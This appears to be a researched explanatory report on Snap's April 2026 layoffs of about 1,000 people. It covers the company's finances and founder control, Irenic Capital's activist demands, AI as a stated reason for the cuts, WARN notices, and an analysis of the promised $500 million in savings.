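# Snap's April 2026 layoffs of about 1,000 people and the part AI played in them

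## Snap before 2025: how it earns money, why it lost money, and its earlier layoffs

Snap Inc. is an American technology company whose main product is the messaging app Snapchat. In April 2026 it announced that it would cut about 1,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told employees that artificial intelligence lets smaller teams do more. By then Snap had reported a net loss for every full year since it went public in 2017 and had laid off staff in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

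### What Snap sells

Snapchat opens to the phone's camera. The user takes a photo or short video (a "Snap"), can add a caption or an effect, and sends it to friends. The app deletes Snaps by default. It also has a map that shows where friends are, a section of Stories from friends and publishers, and Spotlight, a personalized feed of public videos. Many of the effects use augmented reality, which lays digital images over the camera's view so that a user can, for example, try on sunglasses. Snap also makes glasses, now called Specs, that lay digital images over the wearer's view. At the end of 2025, it offered them only to developers.

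An average of 474 million people a day used Snapchat in the last quarter of 2025, according to Snap's *2025 Annual Report*, and most users are between 18 and 34. The basic app is free, and advertisers pay for full-screen videos, sponsored effects and sponsored messages that appear among a user's chats. An advertiser can bid for the result it wants, such as a purchase or an app download, and Snap's software then selects which ad to show to whom. Snap's income therefore depends on how well it can predict who will respond to an ad and whether it can show the advertiser afterwards that they did.

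Advertising brought in 96% of Snap's revenue in 2023, 91% in 2024 and 87% in 2025. Most of the shift came from growth in subscriptions. Snapchat+, which Snap launched in 2022, gives paying users exclusive and experimental features. Snap has since added more expensive plans with more effects or no ads, as well as paid storage for old Snaps. Snap had 24 million subscribers at the end of 2025, 71% more than a year earlier.

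Snap earns most of its revenue in North America, where it has been losing users. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Snap's published results, the region had 94 million of its 474 million daily users and produced about 60% of revenue. Snap earned an average of $10.88 per daily user there that quarter, compared with $1.24 outside North America and Europe. Since the third quarter of 2024, it had lost 6 million daily users in North America and gained 38 million outside North America and Europe.

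### Why it lost money

In 2025 Snap took in $5.93 billion and spent $6.46 billion running the business. About 45 cents of every dollar of revenue went to the cost of revenue, which for Snap is largely computing. Snap rents nearly all its computing capacity from Google and Amazon, so its hosting bill grows with the number of users and how much they do. In the last quarter of 2025 that bill was $0.86 per daily user, according to Snap's investor letter for the quarter. This is a worldwide average, and a user in a poorer market may cost less to host, but $0.86 would leave little of the $1.24 in revenue from such a user for other expenses.

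Snap spent another $1.79 billion, or 30% of revenue, on research and development. It has invested in augmented reality for more than a decade, including five generations of glasses, but has not built a consumer hardware business. It also competes for advertisers with much larger companies. Meta's Instagram introduced its own version of Stories, and Snap says in its annual report that advertisers may prefer the bigger platforms.

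In April 2021, Apple changed the iPhone's software to make it easier for people to stop apps from tracking what they do elsewhere on the device. Snap lost much of its ability to tell whether a person who saw an ad later bought the product, and it says this reduced both demand and prices for its ads.

Snap had a net loss of $698 million in 2024 and $460 million in 2025. Its balance sheet shows an accumulated deficit of $13.9 billion, which is somewhat larger than the sum of all its losses because it also includes share buybacks. In 2025, the deficit grew by $1,211 million, which was the year's loss plus the $751 million Snap spent on them.

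### A profit and a loss in the same quarter

Net income is what remains of revenue after all costs under standard US accounting rules; when it is negative, it is called a net loss. Snap prefers to highlight adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax, depreciation (the gradual writing-off of equipment and other assets), pay in shares and certain one-off items such as restructuring charges. Adjusted EBITDA can therefore be positive even when net income is negative. In the third quarter of 2024, Snap had a net loss of $153 million and adjusted EBITDA of $132 million.

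| Third quarter of 2024 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net loss | −153 |
| Take out interest, tax and other non-operating items (a net gain) | −20 |
| Add back depreciation and amortization | +39 |
| Add back stock-based compensation | +260 |
| Add back payroll tax on that compensation and any remaining items | +6 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | +132 |

Nine-tenths of the gap is stock-based compensation, which is pay that employees receive in company shares. Whether the quarter was good therefore depends mostly on whether this pay is counted as a cost. Snap argues that leaving it out makes underlying trends easier to see, and paying in shares does use no cash. But each new share shrinks the other shareholders' portion of the company, and Snap has spent money to limit this. In 2025 it bought back $751 million of shares, far more than the $437 million of cash that the business generated after buying equipment,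 and the total of shares and share awards still rose by 3%. Net income seems the better measure on this point because it counts pay in shares as a cost.

Adjusted operating expenses apply the same treatment to costs. They cover research, sales and administration, but not the cost of revenue, which includes hosting. In the last quarter of 2025, Snap spent $964 million on those three categories by standard accounting, or $660 million excluding pay in shares, the payroll tax on it, and depreciation. Salaries and other cash personnel costs are the largest part of the $660 million, which makes the figure relevant to layoffs. But it understates what a departing employee cost Snap, because it excludes the part of their pay that was in shares.

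### Who can overrule the founders

An investor who dislikes how Snap is run cannot replace its directors through a shareholder vote. At other listed companies, an investor can usually nominate candidates and ask the other shareholders to vote for them, and if they win, the new board can dismiss the chief executive.

Snap has three classes of shares. The public buys class A, which carries no vote except where the law of Delaware, where Snap is incorporated, requires one. Classes B and C carry votes, and Spiegel and his co-founder Bobby Murphy, the chief technology officer, together control over 99% of the voting power. Spiegel alone can exercise a majority of it. Class A made up about 85% of all Snap's shares at the end of January 2026, so the holders of most of the company's shares had practically no say in who ran it. They cannot put proposals to the annual meeting or cast the non-binding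 vote on executives' pay that is standard at American companies. Snap believes it was the first company to list only non-voting shares on a US exchange.

The arrangement is also durable, because the founders can sell their class A shares without giving up any votes, and if one dies or becomes incapacitated, the other takes over his voting rights. As directors and officers, they still owe shareholders a legal duty to act in good faith and in what they reasonably believe to be the shareholders' interest, but this leaves them a great deal of room for judgement.

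Outside investors who want Snap to change course have to persuade Spiegel, but they still have some influence through the share price. Snap pays its staff partly in shares, so when the price falls it must hand out more of them to provide the same pay. Something like this seems to have happened in 2025. The expense for share pay was flat in the last quarter compared with a year earlier, while the number of shares promised to employees rose by 24%. A low price therefore makes hiring harder and dilutes existing shareholders more, including the founders.

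### Growth, then three rounds of layoffs

Snap had about 3,000 full-time employees before the pandemic. By the end of 2021 it had more than 5,600, according to the Latin Times, and judging by the size of the cut that followed, the number peaked at over 6,000 in mid-2022. The workforce had roughly doubled in under three years, which later gave critics grounds to say that the company had hired too many people. Snap's own counts leave out part-time staff, contractors and temporary workers.

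On 31 August 2022 Spiegel told employees that Snap would cut about 20% of them, which Axios' *Major Snap restructuring to include 20% layoffs, product pullbacks* (2022) put at over 1,200 people. Snap expected all its cost cuts together to save $500 million compared with its second-quarter spending. In *Restructuring and Refocusing our Business*, Spiegel (2022) explained that sales were growing at 8% a year, well below what the company had expected, and that its spending had assumed faster growth. He wrote that a cut this deep "should substantially reduce the risk of ever having to do this again." Snap would now concentrate on adding users, raising revenue and augmented reality. It dropped its original shows, its games and Pixy, a small flying camera, and began to shut down two separate apps, Zenly and Voisey. Spiegel's memo shows that the layoffs reached across the company, although the Latin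 Times later described them as part of a restructuring of advertising sales.

The memo does not mention AI. One would hardly expect it to, three months before the release of ChatGPT.

Snap did cite AI the next time it cut jobs. On 27 September 2023 it closed AR Enterprise, a business that sold augmented-reality tools to retailers so that shoppers could try on clothes or glasses on a screen, and about 170 people lost their jobs. Spiegel (2023) wrote in *AR Enterprise Strategic Review* that the technology Snap had built for phones was expensive to adapt to retailers' websites, and that the company needed its money for its core advertising business. He added that generative AI, which produces images or text on request, had made it easier for any company to build a try-on feature, and so harder for Snap to sell one that stood out. He attributed the closure at least as much to money as to this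 competition, and did not suggest that AI could do the work of the people who were leaving.

Press accounts put this cut at about 3% of the workforce. That is consistent with Snap's later filings, which imply that it had close to 5,400 employees that September, so 170 people would be 3.1%. Snap made another, smaller cut late in 2023, when it reorganized its product team to remove layers of management and speed up decisions (Firstpost, *Snapchat's parent company Snap to lay off over 520 or 10% of employees*, 2024).

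Snap announced its third large round of layoffs on 5 February 2024, saying it would cut about 10% of its staff worldwide. Firstpost put the number at "over 520", while Value the Markets, in *Snap, the owner of Snapchat, is laying off about 10% of its global workforce*, put it at about 530. Both figures are about a tenth of the roughly 5,280 employees that Snap's filings imply for the end of 2023. Snap said in its filing that it wanted to be in the best position to pursue its highest priorities. A spokesperson was more specific in Bloomberg Law's *Snap Cuts 10% of Staff as Social Media Copes With Ad Slump* (2024), saying the company wanted less hierarchy and more collaboration in person. Neither statement mentions AI, although Snap had offered its own AI chatbot, My AI, since 2023.

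Snap recorded $70.1 million in restructuring charges in the first quarter of 2024 for severance and related costs from this round of layoffs, and it excluded them from adjusted EBITDA (Snap, 2024). For that quarter, it reported a net loss of $305 million and adjusted EBITDA of $46 million (Snap, 2024). Adjusted EBITDA would have been negative if it had included the charges.

The reduction did not last. Judging by the growth rates in Snap's filings, full-time headcount reached a low of about 4,730 in mid-2024. It rose to 4,800 that September, 4,911 in December and more than 5,200 by mid-2025. At the end of 2025 Snap had 5,261 full-time employees, just over half of them in engineering roles. That was almost the same number as two years earlier, before the 10% cut.

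## From the "crucible moment" letter to the activist campaign, September 2025 to March 2026

Snap was hiring again in 2025, but its main business, advertising, was growing more slowly than the market. In *14 Years at Snap Inc*, a letter to employees dated 8 September, Spiegel (2025) wrote that growth in advertising revenue had slowed to 4% in the second quarter. The worldwide digital advertising market was growing by 13% a year, and Snap had less than 1% of it.

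### What Spiegel said was wrong

Spiegel compared Snap to a middle child, caught between larger competitors worth trillions of dollars and smaller ones that had lower costs and were increasing their ad sales faster. He wrote that Snap was in "a crucible moment", or severe test, and had to speed up its revenue growth, keep more of its revenue after paying for computing and content, and attract more users. He added that a net profit would help offset the dilution from paying staff in shares, and conceded that the share price "reflects doubt."

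Snap's trouble with users was in North America, where the daily number had fallen 2% in a year, to 98 million. Stories from friends, long a common way to start a conversation on Snapchat, were declining there, and Spotlight had not made up for it. Spiegel put Snap's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, at 52%. He saw a path to 60%, partly by holding infrastructure spending flat from 2025 to 2026 and partly by changing how Snap shared revenue with creators and publishers. He wanted more medium-sized advertisers, of which Snap had reached fewer than 1 in 200. He also acknowledged outages and promised to rewrite unreliable parts of the software.

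Spiegel asked "a team of 5,000" for "extreme accountability" and told anyone who wanted a 9-to-5 job that there were plenty of other companies to choose from, but he did not propose job cuts.

Spiegel discussed AI first as something to offer users and advertisers, then as a tool for Snap's own work. For internal use, he named four priorities: engineering, sales, customer support, and trust and safety, the department that moderates content. AI was generating about a quarter of Snap's code and had automated over half of the moderators' review tasks. The automated share of customer support inquiries had risen from 3% to 67%, which Spiegel said was "freeing team members to focus on higher-value work". He also reported friction between teams that wanted to adopt AI tools quickly and Snap's security staff, who had to worry about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a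 model reads.

Seven months before the layoffs, Spiegel already believed that AI was doing a large part of the work in some departments, but he did not tell employees that Snap would need fewer of them. The letter was meant to rally employees, so he may have had reasons not to say so.

### The plan for squads

The letter's main organizational idea was the squad, a small team responsible for one goal. Spiegel wanted five to seven squads to work like start-ups inside the company on Snap's biggest new bets. Each would have 10 to 15 people and a single leader accountable for the outcome. The squads would show their work every week and run in 90-day cycles, so that weak ideas would fail early. Other teams would supply the shared tools and safety rules.

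At that size, the squads would have been a small experiment employing between 50 and 105 people, or 1% to 2% of the workforce, and nearly everyone else would have stayed where they were. Spiegel argued for squads on grounds of speed and accountability. He discussed AI in a separate part of the letter without connecting it to the squads, and he did not suggest that a squad could replace a larger team.

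Spiegel's evidence was Snapchat+, a subscription started by a small group from several departments. In under three years it had about 15 million subscribers and nearly $700 million in annual revenue, and it accounted for more than half of Snap's recent revenue growth. But Snapchat+ is a single case that Spiegel picked because it succeeded, and its team could sell to hundreds of millions of people who already used the app. A squad working on a product less closely tied to Snapchat would not have that advantage.

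### From more users to more profit

In April 2026 Spiegel described the September letter as a call for a faster, more efficient way of working "while pivoting towards profitable growth". But the letter included net profit as only one of several aims, and still described Snap as on a clear path to one billion monthly users in 2026. The shift in emphasis towards profit is clearer in what Snap told investors over the two quarters after the letter.

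For the third quarter of 2025, Snap reported 477 million daily users, 8% more than a year earlier, and a net loss of $104 million, down by more than 30%. It warned that the number of daily users might fall in the fourth quarter. It was adding more ads among people's chats and starting to charge for storage of old Snaps, and it expected some people to use the app less as a result. It was also testing cheaper infrastructure in regions where it saw little prospect of earning much, even if the service there suffered. The number could also fall because Australia's minimum age for social media was to take effect in December, and Apple and Google were preparing age checks that would lead Snap to remove some young users.

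Daily users fell to 474 million. Snap had given so many reasons in advance for a decline that it is impossible to tell from the total how much of the loss was deliberate. Cheaper infrastructure in poorer markets cannot explain the decline in North America, from 98 million in the second quarter to 94 million in the fourth. Monthly users still rose slightly, to 946 million.

Snap's advertising business was weak in North America in the third quarter. Ad revenue there grew by 1%, compared with 12% in Europe and 13% in the rest of the world. Sales to small and medium-sized North American businesses were growing at more than 25%, but large advertisers in the region, who still brought in about 43% of Snap's worldwide revenue, were spending slightly less than before.

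In the fourth quarter Snap made a net profit of $45 million, which Spiegel presented as an early result of a "strategic pivot toward profitable growth". It had also made a small profit in the last quarter of 2024, $9 million, and then lost money over 2025 as a whole, so one good quarter at the end of the year did not mean that Snap had become profitable. The improvement was real all the same:

| Fourth quarter | 2024, $ million | 2025, $ million | Change |
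|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,557 | 1,716 | +159 |
| Cost of revenue | 672 | 702 | +31 |
| Research, sales and administration | 912 | 964 | +52 |
| Operating result | −27 | +50 | +77 |

Revenue grew five times as much as the cost of revenue, and gross margin reached 59%, one point short of Spiegel's goal. Spending on research, sales and administration, which includes most staff costs, rose. Snap reached its profit by selling more and holding down computing and content costs, without shrinking its workforce. Anyone who wanted profits to rise faster could see that Snap had not yet reduced its large staff costs.

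### A company for the glasses and a deal with Perplexity

Snap planned to start selling Specs to the public in 2026. In late January, it announced that it had formed a subsidiary for them (Hoodline, 2026). The subsidiary's costs still count in Snap's results, but having a separate company makes it easier to bring in outside investors or to sell or spin off the business later.

Snap had meanwhile found a possible new source of income. In November 2025 it announced an agreement to add Perplexity's AI search engine, which answers questions conversationally using web sources, to Snapchat's chat screen from early 2026. Snap said Perplexity would pay it $400 million over one year in cash and Perplexity shares. That was almost 7% of Snap's 2025 revenue and not much less than its net loss for that year. The payments depended on Snap making the feature available worldwide, and the value of the shares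 would depend on the value of Perplexity.

### Irenic Capital's demands

On 31 March 2026 Irenic Capital Management published a letter to Spiegel. Irenic is an activist investor, a fund that buys a stake in a company and campaigns for changes meant to raise the share price. Adam Katz and Andy Dodge founded it in 2021, and it manages about $2.5 billion. Reuters reported that it had successfully pushed for change at other technology and aerospace companies. Its economic interest in Snap equaled about 2.5% of the class A shares, including swaps and other derivatives, which are contracts that let an investor gain from a rise in the share price without owning the shares.

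Irenic Capital (2026) acknowledged that it had no votes to use against the founders. "This is your company," it told Spiegel, and "we can't tell you what to do." It tried to persuade him with Snap's share price. A dollar invested when Snap went public in 2017 had shrunk to 23 cents, and the stock market valued Snap at about 1.2 times its annual revenue, compared with 5.2 times for Meta. Irenic also quoted Spiegel's account of the crucible moment, agreed with it, and complained that he had acted too slowly. It made demands on seven subjects.

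Irenic wanted Snap to spin off Specs, its glasses business, with separate funding, or close it. It estimated that Snap had spent more than $3.5 billion on Specs and was still spending about $500 million in cash a year. If that estimate is right, Specs used more cash than all of Snap had left over in 2025. The subsidiary formed in January did not meet Irenic's demand, because Snap still had to fund it.

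Irenic pointed to the growth in Snap's workforce since before the pandemic. "Like many of your peers, you over-hired," it wrote. "Unlike your peers, you haven't course corrected." This leaves out Snap's layoffs in 2022 and 2024, although later hiring had offset the 2024 cuts.

Irenic held up Meta and the payments company Block as models. It credited Meta's "Year of Efficiency", a programme of cuts announced in November 2022, with "a reduction of ~25% of the workforce" and an increase of nearly 20 percentage points in its EBITDA margin, a measure of profit as a share of revenue. Block, it wrote, "recently announced a 40% headcount reduction by adopting AI to drive efficiencies." Meta's example suggests that an overstaffed company can do without some of its workers, whatever its technology, while Block's suggests that AI can take over work people were doing. Irenic did not distinguish between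 these arguments. Elsewhere in the letter it credited AI with large gains in Meta's advertising revenue per user, so the smaller workforce was probably not the only reason for Meta's higher margin.

Snap's employees received their shares for staying a set time. Irenic proposed that two-thirds should depend on performance, with share price targets of $10 and $15. The shares would have had to rise to about two and a half times their price of $3.93 to reach the lower target. Snap's expense for share pay in 2025 was $1.02 billion, or about 15% of the total value of its shares at that price, so Irenic had reason to call it too high. But the change would have made a large part of employees' pay depend on the share price, which most of them can do little to influence.

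**AI in advertising.** Irenic wanted Snap to shift the money and attention it was giving Specs to better ad targeting. It pointed to Meta and the advertising technology company AppLovin, which had both used machine learning to make ads more effective. Irenic promised that the return on such spending would be "positive and substantial" but gave no estimate for Snap. Snap was already using AI to rank and target ads.

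**Income from AI.** Irenic thought Snap's chatbot, My AI, had plenty of users but "the wrong monetization partners in Microsoft and Perplexity". According to TheWrap's *Snap Inc. Shares Jump Over 13%*, Irenic wanted to replace them with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini. It also saw an "enormous latent opportunity" in Snap's collection of images and videos. Irenic did not explain in its letter how Snap would earn money from the collection or what users would have to agree to first, which is a serious gap for an app on which people send each other private pictures.

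Snap's board had authorized $500 million in share buybacks in February to offset part of the dilution from stock-based pay. Irenic proposed $5.8 billion in buybacks over three years.

**Voting rights.** Each class A share would get one vote. Public shareholders would then hold 36% of the votes, and the founders would keep control. Irenic expected the change to make Snap eligible for certain stock market indices that excluded it, and so to lower its cost of raising money.

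### 1,000 jobs, or 21%

In *Snap Back to Reality: Save Snap Now*, the presentation accompanying the letter, Irenic called for cutting 1,000 employees, TheWrap reported. The letter itself set no target for the number of employees. The website Attack of the Fanboy described the proposal as a 21% cut and quoted Irenic's reason: "AI can and should replace many existing roles." This claim went further than the letter, which linked AI to fewer staff only in the sentence about Block.

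It is not clear how Irenic arrived at 21%. A cut of 1,000 was 19% of Snap's 5,261 full-time employees at the end of 2025. TBPN Digest's *Irenic Capital launches 'Save Snap Now' activist campaign* (2026) rounded it to 20%. A cut of 1,000 would be 21% of a workforce of about 4,760. Snap's headcount was close to that in mid-2024, so Irenic may have used an old figure. Or it may have left out employees who worked on Specs, since it wanted that business gone. It may also have started with the percentage, since 21% of 5,261 is 1,105, which someone could round to 1,000.

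The size of the saving is also unclear. TheWrap reported that the cut "would lower cash personnel costs by $30,000 per employee". If that meant $30,000 for each job cut, the total would be $30 million a year, less than 1% of Snap's spending. If Irenic instead averaged the saving over all 5,261 employees, the total would be about $158 million, or $158,000 for each job cut, which is a more believable amount of cash pay for a technology worker.

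### From $3.93 to $26.37

Irenic said that Snap's share price could rise from $3.93, its close on 27 March, to $26.37, a figure it jokingly called "the false precision of investment analysis". The target is based on a fully diluted share count, which includes shares promised to employees and appears in a footnote to Irenic's letter.

| | 27 March 2026 | Irenic's target |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, fully diluted | 1,689 million | 1,302 million |
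| Price per share | $3.93 | $26.37 |
| Value of all shares | $6.6 billion | $34.3 billion |

At an assumed average price of $15, the $5.8 billion buyback removes 387 million shares and leaves 1,302 million. At $26.37 each, these are worth $34.3 billion, which Irenic rounded up to "around $35 billion". Most of the gain has to come from the company's total value rising about 5.2 times. Dividing that value among fewer shares raises the price by another 30%, for a combined increase of 6.7 times, or the "7x" in the campaign's slogan.

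Irenic's letter contains no profit forecast to justify the $34.3 billion valuation, which is 5.8 times Snap's 2025 revenue. If revenue grew for three more years at 2025's rate of 11%, the valuation would be a little over four times revenue. Investors would therefore have to value Snap's revenue almost as highly as Meta's, although Meta turns far more of its revenue into profit. The job cuts and the end of spending on Specs would help, but much would depend on the improvement in advertising, for which Irenic gave no number.

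The buyback is also demanding. It would cost $5.8 billion, almost 90% of Snap's market value at the time. At the 2025 rate, Snap would generate $1.3 billion of cash in three years after buying equipment, and Irenic estimated that it would have another $1.5 billion without Specs. Unless the business began to produce much more, Snap would still have to spend practically all of the $2.9 billion it held in cash and securities. Irenic did make a large buyback conditional on higher cash earnings, and it assumed that money would be left over to offset new share grants. Snap could also overpay for the shares. If the company ended up worth half of Irenic's target, each remaining share would be worth about $13, and Snap would have paid $15 for each one it bought.

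### Snap's reply and the share price

Michael Lynton, the chair of Snap's board, responded the same day in a statement that TheWrap published. He welcomed shareholders' views and said that the board and management were "focused on building a more efficient, profitable business" while investing with discipline in their long-term plans. He said Snap had already taken steps to improve its cash flow and offset dilution, and would continue to consider others. He neither accepted nor rejected any of Irenic's demands, and he did not mention jobs or AI.

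Snap's shares closed 14.4% higher that day, at $4.60, according to Bloomberg's *Snap Attracts Activist Investor Irenic in Call for Changes* (2026). The rise added nearly $1 billion to Snap's market value, based on Irenic's share count. Investors evidently thought the campaign might achieve something, but the price was still less than a fifth of Irenic's target. The shares had lost 43% of their value since the start of the year.

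## The announcement of 15 April 2026: who was cut, on what terms, and what it was to save

Two weeks after Irenic published its letter, Snap announced job cuts of about the size that Irenic had proposed. On 15 April 2026, Spiegel told employees in a memo that about 1,000 "team members" would be affected, including 16% of full-time employees, and that Snap would close more than 300 open roles. The same day, Snap filed the memo and a presentation called the Investor Update with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, as attachments to its *Form 8-K* (2026), a report that listed American companies use to disclose important events between quarterly results.

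### The reasons Snap gave

In the memo, Spiegel referred back to the crucible moment of the previous September. He wrote that Snap had spent several months reviewing the work it needed to do and had made "tough choices" about where to invest. He expected the changes to cut costs by more than $500 million a year by the second half of 2026 and bring Snap closer to a net profit. He discussed AI only after this, saying he believed it let teams do less repetitive work and move faster. He credited small squads using AI tools with progress on Snapchat+ and other projects. In 2022 Spiegel had listed the products Snap was dropping, but this time he did not name any product or team that would close.

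Snap gave AI more weight in the Investor Update. It described its "jobs to be done" method of matching critical work to small teams and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) and gave figures on the agents' use in coding and customer support.

Snap did not mention AI in the part of the 8-K that discloses the job cuts. It wrote there that it wanted to streamline its operations, move resources to its highest priorities and reach a net profit sooner, "leveraging increased operational efficiencies". Its claims about AI appear only in the memo and the Investor Update, where its legal exposure was lower. Snap formally filed the disclosure of the job cuts, which exposes it to liability under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act if investors lose money by relying on a misleading statement in it. It only "furnished" the memo and the Investor Update, so Section 18 does not apply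 to them, although the general rules against securities fraud do. Companies routinely furnish such attachments, so the choice is no sign that Snap doubted its claims about AI.

### Notice, severance and consultation

Spiegel asked North American staff to work from home that day. US employees who were losing their jobs would get an email within the hour. Staff in other countries would hear more from their managers and human resources.

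Snap offered laid-off employees in the US four months of severance pay, healthcare coverage and equity vesting, as well as help finding new work. Vesting is how shares promised to an employee become their own over time, so someone who left would keep receiving shares for a while.

Spiegel was vaguer about employees abroad, saying Snap would follow local processes and "seek to provide comparable support aligned with local norms." In many European countries, an employer must consult employees' representatives before finalizing large layoffs. Snap warned in the 8-K that such requirements could extend the process into the third quarter of 2026 or beyond in some countries, and it referred to "potential position eliminations". The figure of 1,000 was therefore partly a plan, because Snap could not yet know exactly how many people would leave.

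### Why 16% is not 1,000

For 1,000 people to be 16% of its full-time employees, Snap would have needed 6,250 of them. It had 5,261 at the end of 2025, and 16% of that is about 842. PPC Land's *Snap ad prices gain 10% as advertising revenue rises just 9%* (2026) put the number at 5,381 at the end of March, and 16% of that is about 861.

The most likely explanation is that the 1,000 includes roughly 150 people whom Snap leaves out of its full-time headcount, such as contractors. Snap's wording supports this inference. Spiegel described the 1,000 as "including" the 16%, and a slide in the Investor Update puts "~1,000 Total Personnel" next to "~16% of Full Time Team". Snap did not say in either document who the others were, and gave only the percentage in the body of the 8-K.

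Both numbers are also rounded. If the true share was between 15.5% and 16.5% of either headcount, Snap planned to cut about 815 to 890 full-time employees, which is still well below 1,000.

Many news reports treated about 1,000 jobs and 16% of the workforce as equivalent. Fortune's *Snap to cut about 1,000 jobs, or 16% of its global workforce* (2026), an Associated Press story, did so even though it also gave Snap's headcount as 5,261. The abstract of Levine (2026), *Snap to Cut 16% of Its Workforce in Quest for Profitability*, put the cut at about 1,000 full-time employees. GeekWire's *Snap cuts 95 jobs in Washington state as part of broader layoffs* reported "about 1,000 positions, or 16% of the company's full-time workforce".

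If the 1,000 people Irenic proposed cutting were all full-time employees, Snap's cut was about 150 people smaller than the one Irenic wanted.

### Places and jobs

Layoff notices are the best public record of where Snap cut jobs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, usually 60 days in advance. LayoffTracker's *Snap Inc layoffs in 2026* (2026), which draws on state records, lists three notices from Snap.

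| Location | People affected |
|---|---|
| Santa Monica, California (headquarters) | 247 |
| Palo Alto, California | 73 |
| Bellevue, Seattle and Vancouver, Washington | 95 |
| Total | 415 |

These 415 people are about half of the full-time employees Snap planned to cut. The others presumably worked abroad or at American offices where the cuts were too small to require a notice.

Snap gave the Santa Monica notice on 15 April, and LayoffTracker's *Snap Inc* (2026) lists the layoffs as taking effect the next day. It is unlikely that all 247 people left that quickly. Snap's Washington notice listed departure dates from 16 April to 16 June, so 16 April is probably only the first departure date in California too.

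According to GeekWire, most of the jobs listed in the Washington notice were software engineering roles. The rest included machine learning engineers, data scientists, product managers and recruiting staff. Snap also cut a director of engineering for its AI platform, so the layoffs included people who built its AI as well as people whose work AI might do. The recruiting cuts have a simpler explanation than AI, since Snap was also closing 300 open roles and had less recruiting to do.

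The Washington list covers only about a tenth of the people affected, and it may not be typical. Just over half of Snap's employees worldwide had engineering roles, so even a cut spread evenly across the company would have included many engineers. The Next Web (2026) reported that product and partnerships teams were hit hardest, but Snap did not publish a breakdown by team to confirm this.

Snap also stated in the Washington notice that the layoffs were permanent and unrelated to relocating or outsourcing its operations there, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snapchat to lay off over 90 Seattle, Bellevue employees*.

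Snap kept its glasses business despite Irenic's demand. Notebookcheck (2026) reported that Specs was still due to launch later in the year. Two weeks before the layoffs, Snap bought assets from Rec Room, a Seattle social gaming company that was shutting down, and hired some of its employees to work on Specs. GeekWire could not establish whether any of those employees were among the 95 people cut in Washington.

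### New York's question about automation

Since March 2025, New York's form for WARN notices has included a checkbox for employers to report that "technological innovation or automation" contributed to a layoff. The state asks employers who tick it to name the technology. Snap's answer would be useful evidence, but the company seems never to have had to give one. LayoffTracker lists no New York notice from Snap in 2026.

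The state's size thresholds may explain why. A mass layoff requires notice if it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the staff at a site, or at least 250 (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). A 16% cut at a New York office would be far below a third, so Snap would have to report it only if it affected at least 250 people.

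Even a notice might have revealed little. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that in roughly the first year of the checkbox, more than 160 companies filed notices in New York and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. The legislature had not written the question into the law, so employers could doubt whether they had to answer it. They could also doubt whether it covered layoffs in which AI was only one of several factors.

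California, where Snap reported most of its American cuts, adopted a similar rule too late to cover the April layoffs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on 30 September 2026 that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026). By December, three states had such rules, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

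### The cost of the layoffs

Snap expected restructuring charges of $95 million to $130 million, most of them in the second quarter. They would consist mainly of severance, the cost of ending contracts, and impairments, which are reductions in the recorded value of assets. Snap expected to pay $75 million to $100 million of this in cash. The rest would include the impairments and probably the shares that departing employees continued to receive.

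The charges work out at $113,000 to $154,000 for each of about 842 full-time employees. The 2024 layoffs cost Snap a similar amount, about $130,000 per person. If the 2026 layoffs saved $500 million a year, Snap would recover the charges in ten to fourteen weeks.

### Savings compared with what?

The $500 million is what Snap would save over a full year at the rate it expected to reach in the second half of 2026. It would save less in 2026 itself because the cuts began in April. Snap included the 2026 savings in its guidance, the forecast it gives to investors.

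| Full year 2026, $ billion | Earlier guidance | New guidance | First-quarter spending × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating expenses | 3.00 | 2.75 | 2.53 |
| Stock-based compensation | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Total | 4.20 | 3.80 | 3.58 |

Snap lowered its cost forecast by a total of $400 million. It did not change its guidance for computing and the other costs of revenue, so it expected to save the money on research, sales, administration and pay in shares.

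The last column comes from the first-quarter investor letter, in which Snap (2026) reported adjusted operating expenses of $633 million and $263 million in stock-based compensation and related payroll expenses. At that pace, the two would total about $3.6 billion over the year. Snap had been planning to spend 17% more than that, and after the layoffs it still planned to spend 6% more.

If the layoffs had reduced spending by $500 million a year from the first-quarter level, the total for 2026 would have been about $3.3 billion instead of $3.8 billion. Snap may have measured the savings against its earlier, larger budget, or it may have expected other costs, such as the launch of Specs, to offset most of what it saved on staff. Either way, its guidance suggests that spending would grow more slowly, not fall by $500 million.

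### Savings per position

The saving per position depends on which positions are counted. With $500 million as the total, the possibilities are:

| Positions counted | Number | Saving per position |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees only | 842 | $594,000 |
| Everyone in the announced cut | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| Everyone in the cut, plus 300 open roles | 1,300 | $385,000 |

Snap has not published a breakdown of the $500 million, and no analyst asked for one on the May earnings call, according to the transcript (Snap, 2026).

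The severance terms allow a rough check on whether pay could account for all of the "more than $500 million" in savings that Spiegel promised. If Snap spent all of the $75 million to $100 million in cash charges on four months' pay for the departing full-time employees, their cash pay for a full year would be $225 million to $300 million. This is probably too high, since some of the cash was for healthcare and ended contracts. Pay in shares averaged just under $200,000 a year per employee in the first quarter, which adds about $165 million for 842 people. The total is $390 million to $465 million, somewhat less than Spiegel promised. The pay of contractors and other staff in the cut would narrow the gap but might not close it.

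At the same rates, 300 open roles would have cost another $140 million to $165 million a year, enough to take the total past $500 million. But Snap was not yet paying anyone in those roles, so closing them saves money only compared with a budget that included them. This again suggests that Snap measured at least part of the savings against its planned spending.

Some of the savings may also have come from things other than pay. The Next Web attributed the $500 million to the job cuts "and related efficiency measures", and Snap's later charges included the cost of giving up leases. Snap had set the same savings target in 2022, when it was also closing several products.

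All this assumes that the $500 million includes pay in shares, which seems likely because Snap also lowered its forecast for share-based pay. If it does not, Snap would have to save $500,000 in cash for each person leaving, far more than pay alone could explain.

### The share price

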